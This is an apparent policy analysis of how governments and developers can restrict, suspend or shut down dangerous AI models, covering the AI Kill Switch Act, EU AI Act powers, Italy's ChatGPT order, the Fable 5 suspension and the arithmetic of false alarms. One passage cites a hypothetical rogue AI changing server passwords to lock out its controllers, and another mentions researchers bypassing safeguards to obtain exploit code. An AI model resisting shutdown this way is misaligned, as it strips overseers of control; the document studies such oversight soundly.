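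A pooled fund would solve this, and Illinois already has most of the legal provisions it needs. Its act lets the state agency charge large developers a proportional fee to cover the cost of administering the law. The legislature could raise the fee and have the agency use it to assign auditors and pay them at a fixed rate. Ten teams of eight people at $500,000 per person would cost $40 million a year. Split equally among five developers, that is $8 million each, or 1.6% of revenue for a company that only just qualifies and far less for the others. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because the agency might have only one or two qualified teams left after excluding everyone with a conflict of interest, but the developer still would not choose its own auditor.

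## Restricting or suspending deployment until further notice

A restriction on deployment limits the harm from a model that reviewers or auditors have found dangerous. It can range from a cap on each customer's use to a complete shutdown. Governments have rarely imposed one on a popular AI model. Italy restricted ChatGPT in 2023, and the United States restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. Officials chose to act in both cases, so neither restriction was automatic, and both ended within a month.

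### From slower use to shutdown

| Step | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Slower or capped use | Heavy use by any one account | Every function, in small amounts |
| Selected users only | Use by the general public | Full use by approved organizations |
| Disabled function | One kind of task, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw | Everything else |
| Suspension | All outside use, for the time being | Internal deployment |
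| Withdrawal from the market | Sales and new access in one jurisdiction | Internal deployment, use elsewhere, and copies that customers already hold |
| Shutdown | Every copy the developer runs, including internal ones | Copies that others hold; the stored weights |

A usage cap works against misuse that takes a lot of computing. If an attack on a corporate network takes a model 100 million tokens, the budget evaluators have used for a simulated attack, a customer limited to one million tokens a day would need more than three months for a single attempt. Someone with a hundred accounts could make an attempt every day, so a cap needs identity checks to do much good. It does almost nothing when a single answer is dangerous, such as the missing step in a recipe for a toxin.

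Disabling a function is the least disruptive step for most customers, but no filter separates dangerous requests from harmless ones perfectly. Anthropic's Fable 5 uses classifiers to block hacking requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still gains little. An older model answers the blocked requests instead.

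Most of these steps do not restrict internal deployment. That is acceptable if the worry is that customers will misuse a model, but suspending outside access does little to keep a model from escaping its developer's control. The break-in at Hugging Face, for instance, began in an internal test. A suspension might even increase internal use, because chips that had served customers would become available for research.

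### The AI Kill Switch Act as a procedure

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on July 23, 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the bill is still in the Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats have since elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. He wants Congress to pass the bill before the current term ends in January.

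| When | Who acts | What the bill provides |
|---|---|---|
| Within 90 days of enactment | Secretary of Homeland Security | Must require companies to be able to stop a model, cut off users and shut the system down |
| Within 15 days of learning of an incident | Company | Must report it |
| After finding that an incident has occurred | Secretary | May order the company to act, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the intelligence director |
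| As soon as practicable | Company | Must preserve the weights and operating records, notify users and confirm that it has carried out the order |
| After that confirmation | Secretary | Must verify compliance, for instance by audit or on-site inspection |
| Within 48 hours of the order | Company | May ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force |
| Within five days of that petition | Secretary | Must decide; silence counts as a refusal |
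| Within 60 days of the order | Company | May ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order |

The Secretary's power to order a shutdown is discretionary. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability would be useful even if no Secretary ever used that power, because a company that has never practiced a shutdown may not know which other services depend on the model.

An order has to be proportionate to the incident. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary can order a company to stop running the model, end user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, or shut the system down. This list isn't exhaustive, so the Secretary could probably also order a company to slow a model down. When writing the rule on shutdown capability, the Secretary must also consider milder measures, including switching to a backup system or an earlier version of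 the model.

Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators and lets the company bring the model back later. It also leaves a dangerous model on a disk, where someone could steal it. Unlike SB 1047's "full shutdown", the bill's list of actions does not mention training, so a company might argue that it could keep training a successor.

The official who gave the order would also answer the company's petition, within a week of the order. Keeping the order in force until then makes sense in an emergency, since a developer could otherwise keep a rogue system running by filing a petition. The court might take much longer, because the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. The bill also has no rule on whether the order stays in force during the case.

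The Secretary could issue an order only once an incident "has occurred". Evidence of a credible risk would affect the design of the shutdown capability but would not justify an order. Even with the bill in force, the Commerce Department would probably have needed the export law it used in the Anthropic case, because a user who talks a model past its safeguards doesn't fit any of the bill's covered incidents well. The sponsors' press release, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), nonetheless presents the bill as an answer to that case too, in which the department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

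The Washington Examiner's opinion piece against the bill, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, describes the sort of scenario that motivates the bill, in which a rogue AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. A shutdown order would then be useless unless the company could stop the machines without software that the model controls, for example by cutting the power. The bill leaves the standards for carrying out a shutdown voluntary, which seems a mistake if it is meant for this scenario.

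The bill as introduced has no exit condition, which is its most serious omission. The Secretary need not tell the company what to fix, review the order later, or lift it once the danger has passed. A company that repaired the fault in three weeks would have missed the 48-hour window and would have no right under the bill to ask again. It could still sue within the 60 days, but the court would review the original order, which may have been justified when the Secretary issued it.

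### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can already restrict a model without waiting for an incident, though it usually evaluates the model first. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate models after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The office may do so if the developer's documents aren't enough to establish whether the developer complies with the act, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Each request must state its reasons and a deadline.

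Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request measures from a developer "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask the developer to comply with the act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, a developer that ignores one can face a fine. The act defines withdrawal of an AI system as keeping it from reaching the market, and recall as taking it back from customers or disabling it.

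The Commission may demand safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the article sets no such condition for restriction, withdrawal or recall, even though these measures are harsher. EU law requires any measure to be proportionate, so a court would presumably expect at least as much evidence for a recall. Still, a developer can't tell from the article which finding would lead to its model being taken off the market.

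The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting any measures. If the developer offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This is a sensible way to avoid a suspension, but the article has no rule for ending one already under way.

The Commission could not use these powers until August 2, 2026, when the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. The office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according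 to *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

In September a Commission spokesman said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still asking the two companies questions in late November. It had not announced any restriction, withdrawal or recall. Bot Mutiny notes that legal experts disagree about whether the act applies to the break-ins. One difficulty is that the act regulates models on the EU market, and OpenAI had never put the main model in the Hugging Face break-in on any market.

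The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, appears to have left these powers unchanged. The Commission's text of the act as of July 27, 2026 marks amended passages, and neither article has any. The package's best-known delay is to the rules for high-risk AI systems, which will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

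### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante acted over privacy rather than catastrophic risk, objecting that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately.

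Twelve days later, the Garante set conditions for lifting the suspension. By April 30, OpenAI had to explain its use of data, change the legal basis it relied on, let people object to the use of their data, and ask users in Italy to confirm their age. The Garante set later deadlines for work that would take longer, such as a full age-verification system by the end of September. ChatGPT became available in Italy again on April 28.

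Dividing the conditions this way kept the suspension short, because OpenAI didn't have to meet all of them before resuming service. But a regulator has less leverage once the product is available again.

The legal dispute lasted much longer than the suspension. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine for the violations it had found. OpenAI challenged the fine, and a court in Rome suspended it in March 2025. If ChatGPT had stayed suspended until the courts resolved the dispute, the suspension would have lasted at least two years.

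In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to study how much programmers relied on it. They used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to compare the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Italians also searched more for tools that get around internet blocks, and more of them used Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

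A later paper by the same economists, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found a more mixed effect in data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. After the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones got less routine work done. The drop by half therefore shouldn't carry much weight. The evidence on circumvention is probably more useful for AI safety, because a block in one country inconveniences ordinary users, but a motivated criminal can easily pretend to be in another.

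### Claude Mythos and its selected users

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without a government order, giving access only to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The partners were to find and repair such flaws before other companies' models could exploit them.

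Anthropic also said it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it released models this capable to everyone. On June 2 the company added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards.

One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but with much stronger safeguards. The company had doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, and it reports spending thousands of hours trying to break them, with help from government and outside testers. Perhaps the statement of June 2 was already out of date when it appeared. But Anthropic both wrote the exit condition and decided when it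 had been met, so outsiders could not tell what had changed in a week.

The restriction on the less guarded version never fully ended. In October, Anthropic moved the partners into a larger program with three levels of access, which security teams can apply for. The company still limits the newest version to vetted organizations in security and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

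A restriction of this kind can leave out many people who need the model for defense. By June, Anthropic had given access to about 200 organizations but expected that hundreds of thousands would need such capabilities. It had therefore reached at most about one in a thousand. The partners maintain software that many others rely on, so the benefit extends beyond those 200 organizations. But everyone else had to wait for a partner to find a flaw and then for someone to fix it.

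### The US suspension of Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic received a US government order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they were. The order also restricted internal deployment because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees, though American staff could still use the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off all of them. The programmer Simon Willison, whose script sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026). A developer can evidently stop a model on its own servers within hours, even one with a huge number of users.

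The order gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and reports that many less capable ones found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If that is right, the suspension prevented very little, because an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and officials may have had reasons they didn't share.

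The government lifted the restriction in stages. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26, in a letter that did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, the less guarded model, therefore returned first. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

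By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to some future models, staff to work with its testers, and computing power for its research. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited "significant progress" and a commitment to work on protocols and releases. Nobody outside the talks can tell which of these steps ended the suspension. Some of the promises have little to do with the fault Amazon found. A company has good reason to offer more than a repair when an official can keep its product off the market and hasn't said what it must do.

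Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statute to set out a transparent process. *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) says the actual process was a licensing system that officials deny operating and whose rules they seem to make up as they go. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### How long "until further notice" lasts

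| Measure | What must be shown to end it | Time limit on the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order, 2023 | OpenAI had to meet a published list | None, but OpenAI had deadlines |
| US order, June 2026 | No published condition | None published |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No condition in the bill | None |
| AI Act, Article 93 | No condition in the article | None |

Whoever has the burden of proof loses if the evidence stays unclear, so a doubtful model returns to the market if the government must prove it dangerous and stays off if the developer must prove it safe. In the first days of a suspension, the burden on the government should be light, because officials have to act quickly and the developer holds most of the evidence. This argument is much weaker after a month, when officials have had time to run their own tests and should have better evidence than their original suspicion. A developer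 that refuses them access should bear the burden of proof for as long as it refuses.

The evidence needed to lift a suspension depends on why the official imposed it. If the problem is one known jailbreak, the developer can fix it and an outside team can try the technique again. If about 300 independent attempts all fail, the team can be 95% confident that the technique works less than 1% of the time. But even with a 1% success rate, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 independent attempts. The conditions for lifting the suspension should therefore also require the developer to monitor for repeated attempts and close an account after a few blocked ones.

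Nobody can prove that a model has no other jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote in its June statement that perfect resistance to jailbreaks doesn't appear to be possible for any developer today. An official who demanded it would in effect ban the model permanently.

A suspension based on what the model can do is harder to end, since there is no fault to repair. The developer can add safeguards around the capability, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Officials could also lift the order if circumstances change, for instance once companies have patched the flaws that the model could exploit or once equally capable models are freely available. Officials can reasonably consider the availability of other models, but it would make a bad rule because every developer could point to its rivals, and the least careful company would set the standard for all.

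A fixed time limit prevents an endless suspension, but if every order expired after 30 days, a developer could wait instead of fixing anything. It is better for the order to lapse unless the official renews it and explains in writing what is still wrong. Officials might renew orders out of habit, so the developer also needs a way to force a decision, as drug companies have in the United States. When the FDA puts a drug trial on hold, it must give its reasons in writing within 30 days, and once the company has answered every point, the agency has 30 days to respond.

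AI would need shorter periods than drug trials because models have short commercial lives. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, had replaced it with Mythos 5.1 by early October, and released Mythos 5.2 in November. A four-month suspension would have lasted the whole time Mythos 5 was the newest of these models. Without an exit condition, a suspension can therefore become a ban simply because no official gets around to lifting it.

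The order also has to specify whether it covers later versions. If it names only one model, the developer can retrain it slightly and release it under a new name, but if it covers every successor, it also bans versions without the fault. It is probably best to apply the order to any version that shares the fault, and to let a new version go on sale once it passes the retest required of the old one.

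### People who depend on the model

A suspension also affects people who did nothing dangerous. A company may have built its customer service or software testing around one model, and another model can behave differently enough to break them. Kahn observes that customers, especially in Europe, learned from the June suspension not to rely on American frontier models for anything essential without an alternative. Some began to consider open-weight models, the most capable of which are Chinese. A suspension could therefore move users from a model with strong safeguards to one whose safeguards they can remove.

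An older version is often the easiest substitute. When Willison's script lost access to Fable 5, it returned an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8, which remained available. The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider this option and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rule on shutdown capability. It would also require the company to notify users of an order, as far as practicable. TechTarget advises companies to consider shutdowns in their contracts with AI vendors before any law requires it.

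Advance notice would help customers, but it would also give attackers a last chance to use the model. A law could address this by letting an official keep a few essential users, such as hospitals, connected for a short period. Those users would have to apply in advance, because an official can't check thousands of claims during an emergency. Regulators would also learn from the applications how much damage a shutdown would do, which they need to know before they order one.

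### Models that nobody can recall

None of these orders works well on an open-weight model, because other people already have copies. The developer can take down its own page and ask hosting sites to do the same, which stops some new downloads, but anyone who has a copy can share it. They can also remove the filters, and Kahn notes that researchers have shown that someone with the weights can always find a way past safeguards trained into the model.

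The Kill Switch Act hardly deals with open-weight models. It covers companies that offer a system through a hosted service or a similar mechanism, so a developer that only publishes weights would probably fall outside it. The Secretary must consider how developers make weights available when updating the definitions, but a broader definition would not enable anyone to switch off a copy on someone else's machine. The European Commission could request a recall but would have the same difficulty.

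A government still has some influence over who runs a large open model. The most capable ones need many expensive chips, which most people rent from cloud companies, so ordering those companies not to run them could stop much of the public use. It would not stop a foreign government or a criminal group with its own hardware. Smaller versions, which developers often make by compressing a large model, need far less hardware.

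Open-weight models also limit what suspending a closed model can achieve. In June a security firm reported that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had matched Mythos at hacking. Kahn doubts this because the model seemed able to find many of the same flaws but not to combine them into a working attack on its own. He expects some open model to be able to do that within months. After that, suspending a closed model with the same ability would mostly inconvenience its legitimate users.

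Restrictions on open-weight models have to come before publication. A law could require the developer of a highly capable model to offer it through its own servers for several months first. Outsiders could search for dangerous uses while the developer could still suspend access. The developer would publish the weights only if nothing serious was found. The delay would hurt researchers and small companies, who value open models partly because no one can take them away.

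## Comparing the three responses and putting them in order

A law that includes a review, an audit and a suspension has to put them in order, because they work at very different speeds. The table compares them for a model that is already on sale. In the table, "audit" means an independent risk evaluation, since a compliance audit wouldn't establish whether the model is dangerous.

| | Safety review | Independent audit | Suspension |
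|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | Up to 30 days under the June 2026 order | About eight weeks for a deep evaluation | Hours, if the developer runs the model on its own servers |
| Information needed | A version of the model with reduced safeguards | The same, plus company records and interviews | Only the trigger to start it; test results to end it |
| Cost if the alarm is false | Staff time and computing power | Fees, staff time and some risk of leaks | Every customer loses the model, and the developer loses revenue |
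| Cost if the danger is missed | A dangerous model stays on sale with a clean report | The same, and people trust the report more | If nobody suspends the model, unrestricted use continues |
| Reversibility | A second review can correct the first | A second audit can correct the first, but leaked secrets stay leaked | Access can return within a day, but some customers may not |
| Who bears the burden | The developer and the testing agency | The developer, which usually pays | Customers as well as the developer |

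Of the three responses, suspension needs the least information to start and does the most damage if it is a mistake. Their order therefore depends heavily on how often the trigger is wrong.

### How often the alarm is false

Suppose 5% of models are dangerous enough to exceed the threshold, and a test correctly classifies 90% of both dangerous and harmless models. Among 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 45 of the 140 flagged models, about 32%, are dangerous, so a law that immediately suspended every flagged model would mostly suspend harmless ones.

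The real numbers would be much smaller. If developers released 30 frontier models a year, the test would raise about four alarms, roughly three of them false. A legislature might well repeal the law after two years of mostly false alarms.

The assumption that 5% of models are dangerous matters as much as the accuracy of the test, and nobody knows the true figure. About 8% of flagged models would be dangerous if 1% of all models were, compared with 69% if 20% were. More models will exceed a fixed capability threshold as the technology improves, so a larger share of the same test's flags should be correct.

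A second test helps a great deal if it is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's. It would confirm about 40 of the 45 true alarms and repeat only nine or ten of the 95 false ones. About 81% of the models flagged twice would be dangerous. But a dangerous model now gets through if either test misses it, so nine or ten of the 50 would get through instead of five.

An auditor who reuses the developer's tasks, tools and token budget will also repeat the developer's mistakes. Suppose the second test repeats the first result in half of cases and is independent in the rest. It then flags 95% of the dangerous models that reach it, but also 55% of the harmless ones.

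| How often the second test repeats the first result | Share of twice-flagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|
| Never | 81% |
| A quarter of the time | 57% |
| Half the time | 45% |
| Three quarters of the time | 37% |
| Always | 32% |

Copying a quarter of the results loses about half of the gain. A law that only requires a different organization to sign the report could therefore achieve very little. The law should require the audit to use at least some tasks and tools that the developer didn't supply.

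A low trigger makes this harder. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit thresholds have to balance the demand for audits against the temptation to "churn out" poor ones. An auditor with too many assignments will probably borrow the developer's tests, because they are ready to use.

### One model, three sequences

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model called Heron on March 1, 2027. On March 15, a government test shows that Heron can complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, which counts as a trigger under the law. Outside evaluators need 30 days to check the result. If they confirm it, the developer needs three weeks to build better safeguards, and the evaluators need another week to test them.

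| Date | Suspend, then review | Review, then suspend if the result is bad | Restrict while evaluators work |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 15 | All customers lose Heron by the evening | Nothing changes for customers | The public loses the hacking functions; vetted security teams keep them |
| April 14, if the alarm was false | Heron returns after 30 days | Nothing changes | The hacking functions return after 30 days |
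| April 14, if Heron is dangerous | The suspension continues | The suspension begins, after 30 days of unrestricted use | The restriction continues, or becomes a suspension if users are getting around it |
| May 12, if Heron was dangerous | Heron returns with new safeguards | Heron returns with new safeguards | The hacking functions return with new safeguards |

The US government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before reviewing them. The suspension was a false alarm if other models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could also write the exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and considered both extraordinarily strong. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's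 action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

Running the same requests on models already on sale would probably have taken a day or two, but the suspension lasted more than two weeks. A law that suspends deployment first should require that comparison within a few days.

The law could also reserve immediate suspension for the worst cases. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft severity scale for jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same work. Companies wrote the draft for their own use, so a regulator would want to check where they set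 the levels.

Reviewing first works much better before release, when nobody outside the company is exposed to the model during the review. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks because the filters meant to catch misuse were not good enough. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company also limited its own employees' use of the model and may wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. No customer lost a service it depended on. Anthropic chose this delay itself, but a law could require every developer to follow the same sequence. For an unreleased model, reviewing first and suspending first have the same effect, because the public can't use the model in either case.

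Heron is already on sale, so a review that leaves it on the market gives attackers a month to use it. They may even rush to do so if they hear about the test and expect a suspension.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a restriction can work while testing continues. On June 26, at the government's request, the company limited the model to about 20 approved customers, and in July it opened the model to the public. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it also wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. A complete suspension can't provide that information, because nobody is using the model. Google took a similar step in September without any reported order, temporarily withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

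The way officials restricted Sol is a poor model for a law, though. OpenAI had judged that Sol did not reach its critical threshold for hacking, and no statute set the criteria for which customers should qualify. Quartz (2026) describes the resulting arrangement as a government-curated access list that went beyond the voluntary review in the June order. Representative Lori Trahan complained that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out". An automatic restriction would need a published trigger and published criteria for vetted users.

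### When a missed danger costs a thousand times more

The best sequence depends on how much harm a dangerous model could do during the 30 days of evaluation. Let one unit be the cost of suspending one model for that period. Assume that a restriction costs 0.3 units and prevents 80% of the harm, and let H be the expected harm from leaving one dangerous model on sale without limits. For the 140 flagged models, the total costs are:

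Suspend first: 140 × 1 = 140

Review first: 45 × H

Restrict at once: 140 × 0.3 + 45 × 0.2 × H = 42 + 9H

The same evaluation follows in each sequence, so its later mistakes don't affect the comparison.

| Expected harm H, in units | Suspend first | Review first | Restrict at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 45 | 51 |
| 10 | 140 | 450 | 132 |
| 1,000 | 140 | 45,000 | 9,042 |

Reviewing first is the least harmful response only if a dangerous model does about as much harm in a month as a suspension would. A restriction is least harmful when H is between about 1.2 and 11, and a suspension is least harmful above that. The upper limit of the restriction's range depends mostly on how well the restriction works. If it prevented 95% of the harm instead of 80%, it would remain the best choice until H reached about 44. If H were 1,000, it would have to prevent more than 99.8% of the harm to be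 the best choice, and no filter or identity check is likely to achieve that.

However, a disaster that causes a loss of 1,000 units makes H equal to 1,000 only if it is certain to happen within the month. If a dangerous model had a 1% chance of causing it in that time, H would be 10, and restricting the model would lead to a slightly smaller expected loss than suspending it. With a 10% chance, H would be 100, and suspending the model would lead to a much smaller expected loss.

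If one unit is $1 billion, a thousand units is $1 trillion. A pandemic could plausibly cost that much, but most computer break-ins would cost far less. Restrictions are also less effective against biological weapons, where a single answer may be enough to cause harm. A law could reasonably make suspension the first response to biological weapons risks and restriction the first response to hacking risks, unless the hacking threatened something like a national power grid.

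If H were 1,000, suspending flagged models would not be enough. The test clears 860 of the 1,000 models, and five of those 860 are dangerous, or one in 172. Any model with more than a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous would be worth holding back, so a single clean test would not justify a release. Two independent clean tests would bring the chance down to about one in 1,540, below that threshold. Raman and colleagues recommend erring on the side of safety when data are limited, which here means requiring approval before release.

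Getting a flagged model back on sale would be harder still. If an independent test cleared it after the alarm, the two results would cancel out, and the chance of danger would return to the original 5%. Lowering that chance below one in 1,000 would take three clean tests after the alarm. Few organizations can run even one, so a law for dangers this severe would need more accurate tests rather than more tests of the same accuracy.

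### Defenders who have to wait

OpenAI objects that government-controlled access "keeps the best tools from" the people who need them, including network defenders. Lehane (2026) argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that trusted defenders must get new models quickly enough to stay ahead of attackers. The company also says that Sol is better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, and if so, a delay hurts defenders more than it hurts attackers.

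The strength of this objection depends on whether attackers already have access to an equally good model. If they do, suspending this one puts defenders at a disadvantage and protects almost nobody. If no other model can find the same flaws, a suspension withholds the tool from both sides, and most of those flaws stay hidden for another month. The objection is therefore strongest where a suspension would do the least good, which is another reason to compare the model with competing models before suspending it.

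Restricting the model answers much of the remaining objection, since vetted defenders can keep using it. But 20 customers are far too few, because hospitals, water utilities and small software projects also have flaws to fix and seldom have a contact in the federal government. Defenders should be able to qualify before any alarm, so that on March 15 Heron's developer already knows whose access to keep.

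The objection is weaker against a suspension over loss of control. If the worry is that the model itself will attack other people's systems, even a careful and well-meaning customer may set off the attack by accident.

### Rivals abroad

A US suspension does not delay a developer in China. President Trump postponed an earlier version of the June order, even though it was voluntary, because he worried it could "get in the way" of competing with China, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

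The triggered responses cause a fairly small delay on average. The test in the example flags 14% of models, so suspending each flagged model for 30 days adds about four days per model across the industry. This average understates the problem, because the most capable models, which are the ones that matter in a race, are the most likely to set off the trigger. Still, a suspension of deployment mostly reduces the developer's sales and doesn't stop it from training the next model. A foreign developer would have to follow the same law to sell its model in the United States, although it could carry on elsewhere.

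Releasing a model can help rivals too. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, writes that the June order on Anthropic's models reportedly reflected White House concern about China's access to them. A government that worries about both losing ground to China and giving it access to models can't assume that every delay helps China.

A pause in training is a bigger sacrifice. Johnson reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors letting a federal testing center decide when developers must pause training until safeguards catch up. But a US law could not make rivals abroad pause. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on an industry statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "pace" AI development. This is only a partial answer, because the statement did not ask any company to slow down yet and such tools would take years to negotiate.

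*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a survey of 111 people who work on national security. A majority saw the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. All 111 answered before the break-in at Hugging Face became known, and the respondents did not say how long a delay they would accept.

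### Whether the weakest part decides

Another objection is that a bundle of responses can be weaker than its weakest part. Suppose the trigger catches 90% of dangerous models, the evaluators confirm 90% of those, and an official who may decline to act suspends half of the confirmed ones. The law then stops about 40% of dangerous models, which is lower than the 50% rate at the weakest step.

Outside evaluation could easily become the weakest part. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was reportedly about to lose access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The developers may have had good reasons, but outside evaluators can't correct mistakes in a developer's own tests if they aren't allowed to test the model.

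The order of the steps determines how much such a failure matters. If the law requires a review first, a dangerous model stays on sale whenever the evaluators are late or lack access. If the law restricts the model automatically on March 15 and lifts the restriction only after an outside evaluation, the same failure keeps the model restricted for longer. Nine in ten dangerous models then face limits from the first day, even if the later steps work badly. The developer also has a reason to give the evaluators access. The exit conditions matter so much because the developer needs some protection from slow evaluators.

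No ordering of the three responses helps with the dangerous models that the trigger misses. Auditing unflagged models at random would find few of them, because only five of the 860 are dangerous. Adding a different kind of trigger, such as a serious incident or a warning from an employee, would be more effective. If the second trigger were as accurate as the test and independent of it, and either could start the legal response, the number of missed models would fall from five to less than one. But the number of false alarms would rise from 95 to about 180, and only 22% of flagged models would be dangerous. The case for beginning with a restriction is therefore stronger when a law has more triggers, because suspending that many harmless models would be hard to defend.

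### What experts and the public support

Risto Uuk and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts how well 27 measures from earlier research would reduce the large-scale risks of general-purpose AI. The experts specialized in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They considered a broad range of the measures effective and technically feasible.

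The three measures that stood out were risk assessments before deployment, outside audits of models before deployment, and the reporting of incidents and security information. In each of the four areas of risk covered, more than 60% of the experts agreed these would be effective, and more than 40% included each of them in their preferred combination. The first two correspond closely to a safety review and an independent audit, but suspension was not among the three.

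This is decent evidence that specialists see value in reviews and audits, but it doesn't show that they would prefer them to a suspension once a model had crossed a threshold. A review before release applies to every model, while a suspension is for the few that look dangerous, so suspension can be less popular in general and still be right in an emergency. The survey also measured opinions about policies that hardly anyone had seen in force. The suspension of Fable 5, which took effect within hours, is better evidence that an immediate halt is feasible.

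Experts also tend to approve of most safety measures when they don't have to choose between them. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society on 50 statements about what leading developers should do. On average, they agreed with every statement. Risk assessments before deployment, outside audits and restrictions on how people use a model each had 98% support.

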